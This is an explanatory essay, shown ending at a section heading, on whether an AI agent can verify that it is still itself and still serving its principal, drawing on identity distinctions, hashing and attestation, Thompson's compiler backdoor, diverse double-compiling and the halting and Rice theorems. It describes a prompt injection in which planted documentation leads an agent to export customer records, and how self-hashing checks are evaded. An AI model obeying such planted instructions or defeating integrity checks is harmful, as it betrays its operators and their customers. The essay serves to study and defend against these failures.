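# Can an AI system prove that it is still itself and still doing what its principal wants?

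## The question, and four things "the same AI" can mean

Self-verification would mean that an AI system establishes, by its own means, that it is the system its operators expect and that it is doing what the people in charge of it want. Some writers argue that no software can do this, drawing on results in logic and computer science from the 1930s, especially Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. The question now matters more in practice because companies give long jobs to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan, run code and operate other software over many steps with little supervision.

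Suppose an engineering manager at an online retailer starts a coding agent on a Monday and tells it to update the company's billing service to a new version of its tax library. The agent works until Thursday. It edits files, runs tests, starts helper agents and shuts them down, and condenses its notes whenever they grow too long for the model to read at once. It sends its changes to the billing service through an alias, "billing-live", which the company's deployment system translates into the address of a server. On Thursday the manager asks the agent to show that it is still the agent she started and still doing the job she gave it.

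Agents already work for this long. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its November 2026 model, reports from internal testing that the model can run loosely defined engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. *Harness-of-Harness* (Hu, 2026) describes a multi-day run in which agents built a playable first-person-shooter game over more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing. In *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (2026), the developer Dan Holloran describes a small computer that starts a new coding session five times a day, which comes to about 750 sessions over five months. Each session works on his eight code repositories and leaves proposed changes for him to review. Holloran speaks of agents running his repositories for five months, but no session lasted that long; the code, the schedule and his habit of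 reviewing continued across sessions.

The agent's principal is the manager, acting for the retailer. A principal is the person or institution with the authority to set and revise an AI system's goal. The manager's intent is what she wants done, which can differ from the words of her instruction. For example, she didn't mention invoices, so an update that changed what customers pay would follow her instruction as worded but go against her intent.

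The claim examined here, in its strongest plain form, is that a program cannot verify itself from inside, so something outside it must. In *No AI Can Fully Verify Itself*, the technology entrepreneur Nova Spivack argues that no AI system that can represent its own computations can contain a procedure that always correctly judges what the system does. He calls this result the Self-Trust Incompleteness Theorem. In *The Ineliminable Anchor*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that a system's internal record (everything it can read, including its own logs) may not be enough to determine whether it has drifted from its authorised goal, and that the reference needed to determine this must then come from outside the record. The alias in the billing case comes from their paper.

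### What has to stay the same

Code identity means that the program and its weights, the numbers a model acquires in training, match the expected ones bit for bit. For the billing agent, this means that Thursday's files are identical to Monday's.

Instance identity concerns the running process. The retailer may have twenty agents running on the same weights, and the manager wants the one that has been working on billing since Monday, with the context (the text currently in the model's input) and memory it has built up on that job.

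A behavioural property depends only on what a program does on its inputs, not on how its code is written. An example is "never deploys a change that fails its tests". Two programs written in different languages share every behavioural property if they always respond to the same inputs in the same way. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a behavioural property of a model has to cover the range of things it might do on an input, and a single observed run is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary software.

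Continuity of purpose means that the goal the system acts on is still the one its principal authorised, so it depends on the principal as well as the system. If the manager cancels the update on Wednesday and asks for a security fix instead, but her message never arrives, the agent loses continuity of purpose even though nothing inside it has changed. Li and colleagues distinguish an authorised revision like this from a clarification, in which the principal adds information about what she meant all along. A revision sets a new standard, and drift from then on means departure from the new standard.

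Security engineers have arrived at a similar division through practical work. In *AI Identity*, a survey of standards for agents, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) distinguish the trained model, the configured agent with its prompt and tools, the workload (one execution on one machine) and the delegated authority the agent receives from a human or an organisation. They warn that mixing these up leads to the wrong remedy. For instance, a workload credential establishes that a trusted process is running but guarantees nothing about what that process will do next.

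Neither Spivack's argument nor that of Li and colleagues, even if it succeeds completely, establishes that self-verification is impossible in every sense. Spivack's theorem covers behavioural properties, and he exempts facts about the code, such as whether a model uses a specific weight. He counts "Is this model aligned?" as a behavioural property. That is defensible once someone has fixed the standard of alignment, but the Wednesday message shows that the standard can change while the program's inputs and outputs stay the same. Li and colleagues write about purpose and do not address code identity.

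### Five cases

When something about an agent changes, it is still the same AI in some senses but not in others. In the table below, fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's weights, and a system prompt is a standing instruction that the operator puts before the conversation.

| Change | Code identity | Instance identity | Behaviour | Continuity of purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
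| Exact copy on a second server | Kept | Disputed: two processes share one history | Same when copied | Kept at first, may then diverge |
| Fine-tuned model | Lost | Depends on whether memory and tasks carry over | Usually altered somewhere | Open |
| Same weights, new system prompt | Kept | Altered, since the context differs | Same model, different conduct | Open |
| Provider swaps the model without notice | Lost | The conversation may carry on | Altered, perhaps slightly | Open |
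| New model that serves the same goal | Lost | Depends on whether memory and tasks carry over | Usually altered somewhere | Kept |

A label is not enough to define an agent, because it can be copied along with the agent. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhao and Zhao, 2026) points out that if an operator copies an agent's directory to two servers, both copies contain the same identifier, which doesn't establish which one may act as the sole continuation. Two billing agents could therefore each deploy the update. To address this, the paper's design adds a record of authority. Each handover raises a counter, and cooperating services reject any process that presents an old number. The paper concedes that this does not stop a malicious copy with its own working credentials, which only an outside service can shut out. Even well-behaved copies grow apart, since two agents can express the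 same persona while accumulating different memories, as *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) notes.

Suppose the retailer fine-tunes the model on its own coding conventions. A bit-for-bit comparison now shows a mismatch, just as it would if an intruder had trained the model to leak card numbers. The comparison detects the change but not whether it was legitimate, which depends on who had the authority to make it. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026), a benchmark for long-lived agents, includes this question of authority in its definition of agent identity.

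A new system prompt can do the opposite, remaking the agent while leaving the weights untouched. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, a persistent agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, whose identity consists of text that its software feeds to the model at every session, including a specification with eleven explicit values. If that text is replaced, the same weights produce a different agent. Whether the prompt has changed the code depends on what counts as code. If code means only the weights and the software that runs them, the prompt is an input. Zhao and Zhao use a wider definition and count prompts as part of the agent's versioned body. Either definition works, but anyone who reports that "the code is unchanged" has to say which one they are using.

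Product names are a poor guide here too. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026, were the same underlying model with different safeguards. When a request to Fable 5 triggered its safeguards on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and Anthropic promised to tell the user each time. Code identity could therefore lapse for one answer in the middle of a conversation.

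Other providers switch models without notice. *KBF* (2026), which presents a method for auditing companies that resell access to models, explains that they have a motive because flagship models cost more to run than budget ones and customers cannot directly see which model answers them. In its field study of six platforms, 7 of 28 endpoints gave answers inconsistent with the model they advertised, which is grounds for suspicion, but not proof. *API-TAIL* (2026) models a partial swap, in which the provider sends each request to a substitute with some fixed probability and otherwise to the advertised model. If the provider sent one request in twenty to a substitute, the billing agent would have run on two models all week, and there would be no single answer to which model it is.

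Behaviour is of limited help in telling these cases apart. In the tests in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit flagged a substituted base model 78 percent of the time. It also flagged the correct model 61 percent of the time when the only change was to how much the model reasons before it answers, and 8 percent of the time after a small change to the randomness setting.

Zhao and Zhao provide a real example of the table's last row. They moved a working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, replacing both the model and the software around it, and the agent kept its installed identity, its memory and the identifiers of its past tasks. They say that this does not establish equivalent behaviour. It does not establish continuity of purpose either, because a successor can inherit a task list and misread it. Purpose would continue if the retailer replaced the model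 on Wednesday and the new one read the notes, finished the tax-library update and left every invoice correct. The principal's goal would have governed the work throughout, though almost none of the original weights would remain. Continuity of purpose therefore does not imply code identity.

Code identity also doesn't imply continuity of purpose. Suppose that on Tuesday night someone repoints "billing-live" to the refunds service. The agent's weights, software and notes are unchanged, but it now changes the wrong system. Li and colleagues count this as drift, because they define the goal a system acts on by what its internal description refers to in the world. One could object that the agent still has the right purpose and is mistaken about an address. A second example avoids this objection. While reading documentation, the agent finds planted instructions to export customer records and adopts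 them as its task, so its goal changes while its weights remain identical to Monday's. Otsuka and colleagues describe this kind of attack, prompt injection, as one that needs no change to the underlying model.

Code identity is still useful because testers examined particular weights before the model's release, and the retailer can justifiably rely on their results only if the weights match. But a match provides no new evidence about Thursday's goal.

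### How many agents are there?

The manager's phrase "the agent I started" assumes that there is only one agent. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) doubt that AIs are easy to count. They imagine a household in 2030 that lets a Claude agent improve its slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and works alongside a cluster of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. By then the open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody can say how many actors there were, let alone which of them did it.

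The paper divides the problem in two. Thin identity ties each action of an AI to a human principal, much as banks must tie transactions to known customers. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units with stable, coherent goals, so that a penalty or correction reaches whichever unit was pursuing the bad goal. The paper illustrates thick identity with identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always takes the blame and Betty does not care about her, punishment never deters Betty. If each twin is content so long as either succeeds, punishing one achieves nothing, and the law has to treat the pair as a single agent. The number of agents therefore depends on how their goals are structured, and counting bodies or processes only approximates it.

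An AI system's goals are hard to locate. An agent can split into a swarm, and models from rival companies can work together closely enough to look like one actor. An agent's weights, prompt and context may all be replaced piece by piece, like the planks of Theseus's ship, with no obvious moment at which the old agent ends. Some instances exist for seconds and others for years. A copy can include the weights alone, the weights and the prompt, or the entire history, and each kind of copy has a different claim to be the original. Nobody can yet read a model's goals reliably from its weights, so observers infer them from its behavior, but two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals. Arbel and colleagues ask whether Anthropic, in aligning Claude, is aligning the base model, each fine-tuned deployment or each conversation.

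Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considers for what we talk to when we talk to a language model: the model itself, the hardware that runs it, a "virtual instance" spread over many machines, and a thread that links the successive stretches of computation behind one conversation. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours a virtual entity tied to the conversation's thread of memory. That answer fits a chat better than it fits the billing agent, because the agent condenses its own history and hands parts of the job to helpers with their own threads.

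The manager can avoid part of this problem. If thirty helpers were at work by Thursday, "is this still the agent I started?" may have no definite answer, but she can still ask whether each change to the billing service served the goal she authorised. For the law, Arbel and colleagues similarly propose a kind of company, run by AIs and owned by identifiable humans, that acts only when an action carries the company's digital certificate. Courts would then look for a valid certificate instead of trying to count minds.

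### Hashes, signatures and verifiers

Certificates rely on two cryptographic tools. The first, a hash function, turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length (256 bits in the common standard SHA-256). The same file always gives the same string, changing a single bit gives an entirely different one, and with a sound function nobody can feasibly construct two files that share a string. Anyone who has a trusted hash of the expected weights can therefore check a file of many gigabytes by hashing it and comparing the two strings. A match shows that the file is the expected one, but not that the machine is running it or how the weights behave when run.

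A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed that exact message. A signed message can still be false. And if an agent is copied along with its private key, nobody can use the signature to distinguish the original from the copy, which is why Otsuka and colleagues say that nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an instance without binding it to particular hardware.

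A verifier is the person or program that receives evidence and decides whether to accept it. It has to start from something it already trusts, such as the expected hash or the right public key, because a forger can supply a fake file along with a hash that matches it. In the billing case, the verifier is the manager or a tool acting for her.

### Checking, knowing and proving

"Verify" is as loose a word as "same". To check something is to run a procedure and get a verdict. Suppose the billing agent can read the weight file on its server. It checks the file by computing the hash and comparing it with the one in its notes from Monday, and it finds that the two match.

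To know that its verdict is true, the agent must at least be right, and not by luck. If an intruder replaced the weight file and edited the notes to agree, the same procedure would return the same reassuring answer. If nobody tampered with either, the verdict is true, and many philosophers would say the agent knows it even though it cannot rule out every conceivable trick. Others set a stricter standard, and an argument that no system can "know" what it is running may depend on which standard it assumes.

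Proving it to someone else is different, because the manager needs evidence that an impostor could not have produced equally well. The message "my hash matches" is not such evidence, since any program can print it. Spivack likewise argues that any system, aligned or not, can output "I am aligned". He concludes that such a report is no evidence at all, but his reason doesn't support a conclusion that strong. If honest systems make the report more often than dishonest ones, it is weak evidence, though not proof.

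Quizzing the agent on Monday's instructions does little better. An exact copy would pass, and so would an agent that had the instructions on file but no longer followed them. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect the second failure: an agent can state its name, role, constraints and goals in separate turns even if they are never all active together when it acts.

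The manager can also have proof of something about the agent that the agent itself doesn't know. Hardware in the retailer's server might send her signed evidence of the code the server has loaded, a technique called attestation, without any of that evidence passing through the agent's context.

"A program cannot verify itself" can therefore mean claims of very different strength. It can mean that no program can check its own code, which a single working example would refute. It can also mean that an agent cannot prove to a sceptical principal that it still serves her purpose when its only evidence is its own word and its own records.

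## Whether a program can check its own code

A program can recognise its own source code. A student exercise in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) asks for a program that reads a text file and prints "That's me!" if the file exactly matches the program's source, and "Nope, not me" otherwise. Any working solution refutes the unqualified claim that programs cannot check themselves. But the manager of the billing agent needs to know that the processor is running that source, which such a program doesn't establish. Popular versions of the argument tend to confuse recognising the source with establishing that it is running.

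### Programs that contain their own text

It can seem that no program could even hold its own source code. To print all of itself, a program would have to contain a copy of itself, which would contain a further copy, and so on without end. A quine, which is a program that takes no input and prints its own source, escapes this regress by using a single piece of text twice. A set of university course notes, *Recursion Theorem*, gives an example in the Python language:

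```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name `s`. The second line inserts the template into itself and prints the result. In the template, `%r` marks where Python inserts quoted text, `\n` starts a new line, and `%%` produces a single per cent sign. The output therefore begins with `s = ` and the quoted template, which together make up the program's first line. A line break and the second line, `print(s % s)`, follow. Because the template is both the layout and the text inserted into it, the program doesn't need a copy of itself nested inside another copy.

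The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that the same trick works for any task a program can perform. His recursion theorem had a modest debut: Moschovakis, in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, points out that Kleene stated and proved it in the last two lines of one section of a short note. Take any program T that expects two inputs, the text of some program and some ordinary data w. The theorem guarantees that there is a program R such that, for every w,

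r(w) = t(⟨R⟩, w)

where t and r are the functions that T and R compute, and ⟨R⟩ is the text of R. In other words, R does whatever T would do if someone handed T the text of R along with the data. If T computes a hash of its first input, then R computes a hash of its own source. If T compares its two inputs, then R is Fenner's self-recogniser.

Another set of notes, *A machine that prints its own description*, proves the theorem by building R from three parts that run in sequence. The first part only writes out a fixed text, which is the text of the other two parts. The second part reads that text and works out the text of the first part, which is easy because the first part is just an instruction to write what the second part has read. It then puts the first part's text in front of the rest to complete the text of R. The third part, T, runs on both this full text and the data.

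Fenner stresses that no machine starts out with its own description, and R computes its own in its first steps. He also notes that the theorem holds for every general-purpose programming language and extends to pairs of programs, each of which can hold the other's text as well as its own.

The theorem guarantees that someone can build a program with access to its own text. It does not imply that every existing program has such access, or give any reason to think that a language model can recite its weights. More importantly for self-verification, R gets its text from how its programmer constructed it, without ever inspecting the machine. According to the notes on the three-part construction, such a machine is "not actually able to see itself", although it behaves as if it could.

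Suppose an intruder adds a third line to the Python example that sends customer records to an outside address. The program still prints only the original two lines, because the template has not changed, so its output is identical to the original program's. This does not contradict Kleene's theorem, because the altered program is a different program and nobody has carried out the theorem's construction for it.

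### A program that hashes itself

To find out what is running, a program has to read something on the machine. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) mentions two ways a program can obtain its own code. It can use a quine-like procedure or, on an ordinary computer, copy the part of memory that holds the code. Either method works for the paper's proof that no verifier can judge the alignment of every AI model, but they are very different as ways to check what is running. A quine produces the text that its programmer put in, whereas copying produces whatever the machine returns when the program reads those memory addresses.

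Suppose that each time the software around the billing agent starts, it copies its own code from memory, computes the hash, and compares it with the expected hash that its developer stored. It continues only if the two match. The expected hash has to be stored outside the bytes that the program hashes, because including it would change the result.

An intruder who alters a program's code can also change the stored hash that the program checks the code against. The developer can sign the hash to prevent this, but the program then needs a stored public key to check the signature, and the intruder can replace that key too.

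The comparison is also a weak point, because it is code too, and an intruder can change it so that the program carries on whatever the result. *A generic attack on checksumming-based software tamper resistance* (Wurster, van Oorschot and Somayaji, 2005) describes how designers of copy protection responded. They scattered many overlapping checks through a program, sometimes hundreds, so that an intruder had to disable almost all of them at once. Some designs also used the results in the program's ordinary work, so that a mismatch caused an obscure failure much later, far from the check that had detected it.

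Self-hashing assumes that reading any memory address as data returns the same contents the processor gets when it fetches an instruction from that address. Many processors handle data reads and instruction fetches separately, for speed and security. Wurster and colleagues showed on two common processor families that someone who controls the operating system can make the two return different contents, so that the program reads an intact copy of its code while the processor executes an altered one. Every check in the network then passes, however many there are, because each reads the intact copy. The attacker does not need to understand how the checks work, and the program runs at close to full speed. A journal version, *Hardware-assisted circumvention of self-hashing software tamper resistance* (van Oorschot, Somayaji and Wurster, 2005), extended the result to most general-purpose processors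 of the time.

Giving an attacker control of the operating system is a strong assumption, but it is the normal one for software that has to protect itself on someone else's computer. Within months, the conference slides *Strengthening Self-Checksumming via Self-Modifying Code* (2005) proposed a defence in which the program modifies its own code as it runs. If the code that is checked and the code that runs are different copies, a change that reaches only one of them should reveal that they are separate. Wurster and colleagues had already accepted that a program might notice a particular version of their attack through small changes in the system's behaviour. But they expected attackers to do better in the resulting arms race, because an attacker can revise an attack faster than a vendor can update software already in use. The stronger alternatives they list rely on something outside the program,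 such as special hardware, a trusted remote server or a trusted operating system.

Self-hashing still catches accidental damage very well, because a failing disk or a botched update does not change the stored hash to match the damage. How far a match can be trusted depends on who could have interfered and how much of the machine they controlled.

### Whether a program can tell that its computer is simulated

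The operating system may itself be running on an emulator or a virtual machine. An emulator imitates a processor's instructions in software. A virtual machine behaves like a complete computer, but a program called a hypervisor controls it and shares the real hardware between it and other virtual machines. Whoever controls these layers controls everything the software above them can read, so it would help if a program could at least detect them.

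Researchers appear to disagree about whether virtual machines can be detected. Garfinkel, Adams and colleagues (2007) surveyed the differences between real and virtual hardware and concluded that it is "fundamentally infeasible" to build a virtual machine that a determined investigator could not tell from the real thing. Gueron and Seifert (2009) reached the opposite conclusion, as the title of their paper, *On the impossibility of detecting Virtual Machine monitors*, indicates.

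A later paper, *On the Impossibility of a Perfect Hypervisor* (2025), supports part of each side's position. It defines a hypervisor as perfect if every program behaves under it exactly as on bare hardware and it uses no extra time or resources. No test run from inside could detect such a hypervisor, but the paper also proves that none can exist on a machine with finite resources.

Some discrepancy therefore exists on any real machine, but a program still has to find it, and needs information about how real hardware would behave to recognise it. To check whether its instructions are running too slowly, for example, the program needs a figure for their normal speed and a clock that the hypervisor does not control. If the hypervisor supplies the only clock, it can slow the clock along with everything else.

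Even if a billing agent correctly detected a hypervisor, the retailer's manager would not learn much. Cloud companies routinely rent out virtual machines, so the agent might have discovered only that it was on an ordinary rented server. She wants to know whether the hypervisor is interfering, and its presence is no evidence of that.

### Thompson's compiler

In the cases so far, an intruder changed a program after its developer had built it. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described a way to corrupt a program while it is being built, so that even its developer would find no bad code in the source. A compiler turns source code into an executable, the form that a processor runs. The compiler for the C language is itself written in C, so each version compiles the next.

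*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) begins with a harmless consequence of this. C programmers write `\n` for a new line, and Thompson supposes he wants to add `\v` for a vertical tab. The existing compiler does not recognise `\v`, so he writes the character's numerical code, 11, into the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. He can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the installed compiler already translates `\v` as 11. Every later compiler still translates `\v` as 11, although the number no longer appears in the source.

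A Trojan horse, malicious code hidden in a useful program, can be passed on in the same way. Thompson added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and miscompiled it, so that it accepted a password he had chosen as well as the user's own. He then added code that recognised the compiler's own source and used the quine technique to insert both additions into the output. After compiling this source once and installing the resulting executable, he could delete both additions from the source, and anyone who used that executable to recompile the clean source would still get a compiler containing the Trojan horse. He concluded that inspecting source code, however closely, cannot protect a user from untrusted code, and that the same trick would work in an assembler, a loader or a processor's microcode.

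*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a natural self-test, the regeneration check, in which a compiler compiles its own source and the tester compares the output with the compiler itself. The check can't detect a well-made corrupted compiler, because it reproduces itself exactly, just as an honest one does. According to *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Thompson tried the attack on other people but never released the compiler externally. His first attempt had a bug that made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. Its users noticed the growth and experimented with the compiler until the self-reproducing part broke. Thompson was not sure that they ever understood what they had found.

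### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's reply to Thompson is to bring in a second compiler. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in a very short posting in 1998, and Wheeler developed it, named it diverse double-compiling and proved that it works under stated assumptions. In the simplest case, a tester has a suspect compiler A, its published source code S, and an unrelated compiler T that can also compile S. The supplier says that A is what S becomes when it compiles itself. The tester then proceeds as follows:

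1. Compile S with T, which gives a new compiler X.
2. Compile S again, this time with X, which gives a compiler Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

If c(S, T) stands for the result of compiling S with T, the test is whether A = c(S, c(S, T)).

X will almost certainly not match A, because different compilers translate the same source into different instructions. This doesn't affect the test, because executables with different instructions can still behave the same way. Wheeler gives the example of a program that prints the sum of 2 and 2. Two compilers will turn it into different executables, but both executables will print 4. Similarly, X and an honest A are translations of the same source, so they should produce the same output when they compile S. For an honest A, that output is A itself. If A hides a Trojan horse that T did not pass on to X, then Y will be clean and will not match A.

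Wheeler checked the argument with an automated theorem prover and applied the method to four compilers, including GCC, a large, widely used C compiler. Other researchers had deliberately corrupted one of the four, a small Lisp compiler. The method reproduced the correct version of that compiler exactly, and the result differed from the corrupted version.

The proof depends on several assumptions. T must implement the programming language as S requires, and the compiler that S describes must always give the same output for the same input. Above all, the tester needs good reason to believe that the compiler T, the test machine and the comparison tool contain nothing that would affect this test. T may be slow, or even malicious in ways that don't affect how it compiles S.

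A match shows that the executable corresponds to the source, but somebody still has to read the source to check that it is harmless. Because testers rarely prove that T is clean, Wheeler compares a pass to legal proof rather than mathematical proof. An attacker could beat the test by corrupting T in exactly the same way as A, but the defender can choose T after the attack and can repeat the test with several compilers.

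A pass is stronger evidence when the compilers and machines differ more. The developers of GNU Mes, a compiler meant as a trustworthy starting point for building whole systems, got bit-for-bit identical results on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC. Wheeler welcomes this but says it raises confidence only to a limited extent, because all three tests relied on versions of the same compiler, the same kernel and many of the same libraries.

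The tester must also examine the copy of A that actually runs. Wheeler warns that a corrupted system might supply a clean executable for inspection and run a different one. Self-hashing fails for the same reason, since the code that is read may not be the code that is executed. He recommends shutting down the suspect system and extracting the executable directly from storage.

Diverse double-compiling could cover the conventional software around the billing agent's model, but it offers much less for the weights. It lets people review source code instead of an executable, and a model's weights have no human-readable source. Even if a developer could repeat the training and get identical weights, a reviewer would still have no text specifying what the model does.

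### Missing information, not undecidability

In each of these failures, the program gets exactly the same evidence in an honest situation as in a compromised one. A program that follows fixed rules must return the same verdict on the same evidence, so it is wrong in one of the two situations. Choosing at random only divides the errors between them. More computing power or a better algorithm would not help, because the program lacks the information to distinguish the two. Li and colleagues prove a general version of this about a system's records.

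Undecidability is a different obstacle. It means that no single procedure gives the right answer for every program, even when it has each program's complete text. Comparing two hashes or two executables, by contrast, takes a known, finite number of steps and always gives an answer. An engineer can determine what was on a server's disk by removing it and hashing its contents on a clean machine, and hardware attestation can supply evidence about what the server loaded. But checking the server from outside would not give the engineer a procedure that decides, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

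The usual proofs of undecidability even rely on a program being able to obtain its own text, contrary to the popular claim. To prove one such result, Fenner supposes that some procedure can predict what any program will do. He then uses Kleene's theorem to construct a program that obtains its own text, gives it to the procedure, and does the opposite of the prediction.

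## What the halting problem does and does not rule out

The usual proof of the halting theorem, which goes back to Turing, also relies on a program that obtains a prediction about itself and then does the opposite. The theorem concerns whether a given program, started on a given input, will ever stop. If the program does stop, running it will eventually show this, but a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

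The halting theorem is that no program H can take the text of any program and any input, always finish, and always answer correctly whether that program stops on that input. To prove it, suppose that someone has written such an H. Kleene's theorem lets a programmer use it to write a program D that works as follows:

1. D works out its own text.
2. D runs H on that text and on whatever input D has received.
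3. If H answers "it stops", D enters an endless loop. If H answers "it runs forever", D stops.

H is wrong about D whichever answer it gives, so no such H exists. The proof relies on H always finishing. If H could run forever without answering, D would run forever too, and H would not give a wrong answer.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare H to a library catalogue that predicts whether each book's author will write a sequel. One author looks up her own book's entry and does the opposite of what it predicts.

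If H existed, it could also settle questions in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A few lines of code can search for a counterexample and stop if they find one. H could settle the conjecture by determining from the code whether the search ever stops.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from stopping to behaviour in general. Rice's theorem is that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can always finish and correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property.

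*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof, which turns any question about halting into a question about the property. For the property "never prints 1", a programmer can take any program M and input w and write a new program T that runs M on w without displaying anything and then, if M halts, prints 1. T prints 1 if and only if M halts on w, so a program that could decide which programs never print 1 could also decide halting, which is impossible. For another property, the programmer replaces the printing step with the behaviour of a program chosen so that either it or a program that does nothing has the property, but not both.

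The theorem covers whether an agent ever takes an action outside its permitted set, which is one of Melo and colleagues' examples. It does not cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than a thousand lines, which anyone can check by counting.

### Two theorems about AI systems

Researchers have applied these results to AI for some years. Melo and colleagues credit Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, with a similar argument about whether an AI system would harm humans. The theorem that Spivack calls Self-Trust Incompleteness has three premises:

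1. The system can run programs and represent its own computations, including questions that refer to themselves.
2. The property to be certified is behavioural, and some programs have it while others lack it.
3. The system contains a certifier that always finishes and always answers correctly, for every program put to it, whether that program has the property.

The three therefore cannot all be true, so a system that satisfies the first premise has no such certifier for any property that satisfies the second. In *Research Abstracts*, Spivack divides the first premise into two conditions: whenever the system can run a certifier, it can also run a procedure that acts against the certifier's verdict, and the system's programs can refer to their own text.

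The proof resembles Turing's. It takes one program that has the property and one that lacks it, then constructs a program D that runs the certifier on D itself. If the answer is yes, D behaves like the program that lacks the property, and if the answer is no, D behaves like the one that has it. Spivack checked his proof in Lean, a language for writing machine-checkable mathematics, so the conclusion does follow from the premises. However, the third premise requires the certifier to judge every program, which is much more than the billing agent needs. The proof shows that the certifier fails on D, a program designed to defeat it, and the agent's manager has no reason to ask about D. The "self" in "self-certifier" refers to where the certifier runs, not to which programs it must judge.

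Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues concerns the future. A principal fixes a goal and wants to know whether a system will keep it forever. For any program P and input x, they construct a system that starts with the authorised goal, simulates P on x one instruction at a time, and switches to another goal if P stops. If the authorised goal is to print 0 at every step and the other goal is to print 1, the system looks like this:

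```
z = 0
repeat forever:
    if P has not stopped: run one more instruction of P on x
    if P has stopped: z = 1
    print z
```

The variable z records which goal the system is acting on. Every round finishes, even if P never does, because the system runs only one instruction of P per round. If P counts to three and stops, the system prints a few zeros and then ones forever. If P is a search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the system keeps its goal forever if and only if the conjecture is true.

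The argument then runs as follows:

1. The class of systems under consideration contains a system like this for every P and x.
2. Each such system keeps its authorised goal forever exactly if P never stops on x.
3. No program that always finishes can correctly decide, for every P and x, whether P stops on x.
4. Therefore, no program that always finishes can correctly decide, for every system in the class, whether it will keep its goal forever.

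Premise 1 allows the systems unlimited memory and running time. Premise 2 is easy to confirm from the code, and premise 3 is Turing's theorem. Li and colleagues build these systems explicitly rather than use Rice's theorem, because that theorem applies only to behavioural properties. To apply it to a goal, they would first have to show that keeping the goal is a behavioural property.

### One system or every system

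Both theorems are about a certifier for a whole class. Suppose instead that the manager asks whether one particular agent, with Thursday's exact weights and software, could ever deploy a change that fails its tests. The answer is either yes or no, so either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is correct. In that trivial sense a single yes-or-no question is always decidable, even when nobody knows the answer. But the manager needs a way to find the answer and a reason to believe it, which the theorems do not rule out.

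For some programs it is easy to find both. This one never prints 1:

```
n = 0
while True:
    n = n + 2
    print(n)
```

A short proof can establish this, though no amount of testing could, because the program runs forever. Before the first round, n is 0, which is even. Adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, so n is even after every round. Since 1 is odd, the program never prints it. A programmer can attach this proof to the program, and a simple checker can confirm each step without running the loop.

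The program can even do the checking itself. Suppose a programmer puts a proof checker in front of the loop and uses Kleene's method to give the program its own text. The program reads a proof from a file and starts the loop only if the checker accepts it as a proof that a program with this text never prints 1. The proof must also cover the checker, which is easy if the checker contains no instruction to print. In this way, the program verifies a property of its own behaviour. The result is reliable if the checker is sound and the text the program checks is the text the computer is running.

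Not every harmless program has a proof like this. If every program that never prints 1 had one, a certifier could run any program while searching through all possible proofs about it. Eventually, either the program would print 1 or the search would find a proof that it never does. Rice's theorem rules out such a certifier, so any sound proof system misses some harmless programs, a fact closely related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. But developers can avoid building programs that they cannot prove anything about, and Melo and colleagues recommend this for AI. They would start with a few components proven to have the desired property and a few operations proven to preserve it, and build only systems that combine them. This gives an infinite supply of systems with the property, although no procedure could identify every system that has it.

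It is much harder to prove anything about the billing agent than about a four-line loop. A model's weights don't come with a convenient fact like "n is even", and nobody has defined "serves the retailer's purpose" precisely enough to prove it. These serious obstacles come from the model's size and the lack of a specification, and they would remain even if Turing's theorem were false.

The theorems do apply to some infinite sets of questions about a single system. If the agent runs any code that users give it, with no limit on time or memory, the manager may want to know which requests would keep it running forever. A program that could answer this for every possible request would solve the halting problem. A time limit on each request removes the problem, because the agent then always stops.

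Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, go much further. They argue from the halting problem and Gödel's theorems that misalignment is inevitable in sufficiently general AI systems, and that people should therefore rely on a variety of competing agents to keep one another in check. But undecidability does not make misalignment inevitable. For example, an interpreter can run any program it receives but delete every 1 from the output before printing. It never prints 1, yet it is as general as a computer can be, because programs can express their results in other symbols. In the paper's experiments, ten debates among language models on ethical topics, open models changed their opinions more readily than proprietary ones. This is evidence about how easily one model can influence another, but it doesn't show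 that undecidability makes misalignment inevitable.

### Why an outside verifier faces the same limit

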